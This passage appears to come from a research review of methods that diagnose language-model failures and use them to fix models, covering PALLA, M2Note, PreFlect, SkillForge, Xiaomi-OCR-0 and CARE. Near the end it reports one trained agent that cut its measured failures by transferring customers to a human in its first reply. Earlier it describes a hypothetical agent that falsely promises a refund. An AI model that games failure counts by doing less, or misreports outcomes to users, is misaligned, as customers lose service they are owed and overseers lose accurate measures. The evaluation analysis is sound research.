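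Kim and colleagues compare their filters with unfiltered output and, for two of the four tasks, with a grammar that blocks invalid text. They don't report testing filters written from the same errors without grouping, although their algorithm could produce these if every error were put in one group. So the results show that the filters work, but not how much the grouping contributed.

An executable category avoids several of the problems that annotators have. It always gives the same text the same label, and a team that changes the definition can relabel all its old failures by running the new program. GPT-5.4-mini might not write the same 20 filters a second time, but anyone can reuse the ones it wrote.

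Filters have a much narrower scope. A filter needs a pattern in the text, and no pattern in "$8" shows whether a model misread the jacket question or miscalculated. The pattern also has to appear early enough. If `list.print` is invalid but `list.printAll` is valid, a filter can't reject the first without blocking the second. A filter made for one model may not suit another. Rejecting any answer that begins with blank space works for Qwen2.5-1.5B because such answers are nearly always empty. Google's Gemma 3 12B often starts valid programs with a blank line, so the same filter would reject most of its work. Gemma's own filters caught only 4.0% of its TypeScript errors, because 95.0% of its programs already compiled and PALLA had only 25 failures to learn from.

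### Notes and instructions written from failures

Most weaknesses are easier to describe in words than in code. *M2Note* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a notebook for models that answer questions about images. After a wrong answer, the model writes down the subject of the question and guidance for next time. For questions about the structure of sugars, for example, the guidance is to find the carbonyl group and check its position. The model either adds the note to the notebook or merges it with an existing one. For each later question, the software adds the closest note to the prompt.

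The system works through 16 questions at a time. After writing notes, it runs the same 16 again and discards the changes if accuracy has fallen. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this check on Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Version | MathVista | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 73.2% | 67.1% | 62.1% |
| Notes without the check | 76.2% | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Notes with the check | 77.3% | 68.4% | 63.9% |

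Without the check, the notes made the model worse on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, which suggests that guidance can sound sensible and still do harm. The check is fairly weak, because one answer changes a batch's accuracy by 6.25 points and the notes are tested on the same questions they were written from. The MathVista and MMMU scores are more convincing because they come from held-out questions, whereas on MMStar the system wrote notes from the test questions as it went along.

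Li and colleagues merge notes because they think memories of individual cases are repetitive and generalise poorly. Their main experiments don't test this, because they compare the notebook with using no notes and with methods that retrain the model, but not with a notebook of unmerged notes. The gain on MathVista is therefore good evidence that taking notes helps, but it provides little evidence about whether sorting them does.

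Sharing notes between models can also lower performance. Notes from Qwen3-VL-8B lowered the MMMU score of the stronger Qwen3-VL-Plus from 77.9% to 76.8%, whereas Plus's own notes raised it to 79.3%. Two models with failures in the same weakness category may still need different advice.

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did remove the categories and measure the result. PreFlect makes an agent review its plan for known types of error before acting on it. To find these types, the researchers ran an agent three times on each question in a set and kept the questions with at least one success and one failure. A model explained what separated the successes from the failures and merged its explanations into categories. The researchers edited these by hand, leaving three: not checking an answer against every condition in the task, choosing an ineffective tool, and reading sources too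 superficially. Each category came with a description and short examples of success and failure.

The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The counts follow from the published percentages:

| Version | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 76 | 46.06% |
| PreFlect without the error categories | 83 | 50.30% |
| PreFlect without replanning during the task | 85 | 51.52% |
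| Full PreFlect | 96 | 58.18% |

PreFlect solved 13 more tasks with the categories than without them. Without them, it did hardly better than two older methods in which an agent reflects after failing, which solved 82 tasks each. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the fair test. But removing the categories also removed the examples, so the agent lost all its information about past failures. The study did not test a version that shows the agent the same examples without category names or descriptions. The gain is also uncertain, because each version apparently had one attempt per task. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −3 to +19 percentage points for the difference.

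The review found a serious error in 74.44% of plans, and 64.92% of the errors were unchecked conditions. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of a basic gap in the agent's planning. They may be right, but the reviewing model had only three types of error to look for, and they don't report how many of the rejected plans would have failed.

*SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses categories of failure to rewrite the instructions of an agent that drafts replies for Alibaba Cloud's technical support staff. A judge model compares each draft with the reply that a human expert sent, then checks the poor drafts for four kinds of failure: missing or wrong knowledge, misuse of tools, bad clarifying questions and unsuitable style. If a draft has several, its main category is the one that comes first in that list. The system counts the failures in each category, one agent traces them to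 passages in the instructions, and another agent edits those passages.

The study covers 1,883 support tickets in date order. It used failures from the first three quarters of the tickets for three rounds of editing and kept the last quarter only for testing. Over the three rounds, the share of replies consistent with the expert's rose by 9.2 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on whether experts or one of two automatic methods had written the original instructions. This is good evidence for the whole procedure because the test tickets came after those used for editing. But Liu and colleagues don't report testing an editing agent that read the same failed drafts without the four categories, and such an agent might well have found the same gaps.

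### Training data made from diagnosed errors

A developer can also generate new training examples that resemble a model's failures. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), by Xiaomi's SeerRay team, describes doing this for a small model that converts images of documents into text, tables and formulas.

The team looks for document regions where several specialist models agree but its own model gives varying answers. It compares those answers with verified references, and an agent sorts the confirmed errors into recurring patterns, such as tables with merged cells or nested formulas. The agent then reconstructs each difficult example and produces variants that keep the difficulty but change the text, fonts and layout.

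Before anyone analyses the errors, the team sets aside some source documents for validation. All regions from one document stay on the same side of the split, along with near-duplicates and any synthetic variants. Otherwise, a model trained on one half of a page could appear to have overcome a weakness when it had only memorised the page's fonts and layout. The team also keeps the validation documents out of the ordinary training data. After training, it tests the model on the validation set and runs a separate regression check for tasks the model now does worse. Depending on the results, the agent accepts the new data, adjusts it or goes back to the diagnosis.

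The team uses the validation set repeatedly to choose the data and decide when to stop, so it isn't a final test, as the report acknowledges. A recipe can do well on it partly because the team tried many recipes. Looking for answers that vary may also miss the most stable weaknesses. If the model misreads a certain kind of table the same way every time, its answers don't vary and the table doesn't enter the pool.

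The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* gives the model's score on OmniDocBench, a test of document conversion, as 96.83, close to the best result in its comparison. The report tests several parts of the training separately, but not the data made from diagnosed errors. To show that the diagnosis helped, the team would have to train a second model with the same number of variants built from randomly chosen failures.

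### Wrong causes in a repeated loop

A wrong cause label in a one-off analysis may waste one repair. If a system automatically trains on its own diagnoses, a wrong label changes the model that produces the next set of failures.

Suppose a refund tool reports success when no refund has gone through. The agent tells the customer the money is on its way, and a judge model labels this "made a false promise". Training on that label could teach the agent to disregard the tool's success reports. After engineers repair the tool, the agent would still refuse to confirm real refunds, and the judge might label these refusals as a new weakness that needs more training. A faulty judge is harder to notice than a faulty tool. If the judge flags a harmless phrase, training removes the phrase and the judge then reports fewer failures, so the training appears to be working.

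Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to prevent this in a customer-service agent for a food-delivery company. An outside model inspects the agent's conversations, and a separate review has to confirm each failure. The system then looks for the cause before any training takes place:

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Create a training example |
| Instructions or company policy | Rewrite them |
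| A tool or the surrounding software | Repair it |
| The judge or the inspection | Recalibrate the judge and discard the label |
| Infrastructure, such as a timeout | Restore the service and give no quality label |

Where possible, the system replays the failure and varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately. The tool is the likely cause if the refund agent makes its false promise only when the tool returns a false success, and the model is the likely cause if the agent makes the promise whatever the tool returns. When replay can't separate the causes, a failure can keep several of them or the label "unknown". Cases without an isolated cause don't become training data. This rule loses some useful examples, but it makes the model less likely to learn to work around faults elsewhere in the system. If a tool failed first, the case goes to the engineers even if the model made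 a mistake later, because the model was working with bad information.

After five rounds of training, the agent's rate of confirmed failures in a fixed set of 559 simulated conversations fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the company wanted to replace. But the same procedure finds failures for training and counts them in this test, though in different conversations, so some of the fall could reflect the procedure's biases. Measures that don't depend on it improved less clearly. The share of simulated cases that the agent handled correctly rose from 93.0% to 94.1%, against GPT-5.4's 96.8%. In live use, customer satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, though the final difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.47).

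Jiang and colleagues compare several ways of training on the repaired examples, but they don't compare training with and without the search for causes, so the effect of that search is still unmeasured, though the reasons for it are strong. A direct test would train one model only on failures the system attributes to the model and another on an equal number of confirmed failures, whatever their cause.

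### Why a falling share is weak evidence of repair

After a repair, a team may want to show that the weakness it worked on now makes up a smaller share of the failures. This is weak evidence, because the shares must add up to 100% and any category can shrink when another one grows. Suppose a model fails 200 of 1,000 questions and a team tries to reduce its misreadings. Here are three possible results on the same questions:

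| | Misreading | Calculation | Formatting | All failures | Misreading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 | 50% |
| Misreadings halve | 50 | 60 | 40 | 150 | 33% |
| Formatting gets worse | 100 | 60 | 140 | 300 | 33% |
| Every category halves | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 50% |

Misreadings fall to 33% of failures if the repair works, but also if the team repairs nothing and breaks the formatting. If every kind of failure halves, the share stays the same. Counts of each kind of failure distinguish these three results, provided that the number and difficulty of the questions, the judge, and the judge's instructions stay the same.

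PALLA's first round of filters reduced syntax errors with the compiler code TS1005 from 260 to 7 among 500 TypeScript programs, while TS2304 errors, which concern undefined names, rose from 23 to 51. TS2304's share of the two codes' combined total rose from 8% to 88%, mostly because there were far fewer syntax errors. Some of the 28 additional TS2304 errors may be in programs that previously failed on their syntax first, in which case the filters revealed those errors rather than caused them.

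In SkillForge, knowledge failures stopped falling after the first round of editing, while the other three kinds of failure kept falling. Knowledge failures must therefore have become a larger share of the total, even though the agent got no worse. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this plateau to human experts who gave contradictory replies to similar tickets, which editing the agent's instructions cannot fix.

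Failure counts can also mislead if a model avoids failure by doing less. When Jiang and colleagues tried a different training method on the same repaired examples, confirmed failures fell to 1.88%, slightly lower than with the method they adopted. But the model had learned to transfer customers to a human in its first reply, and it handled only 15.1% of the simulated cases correctly.
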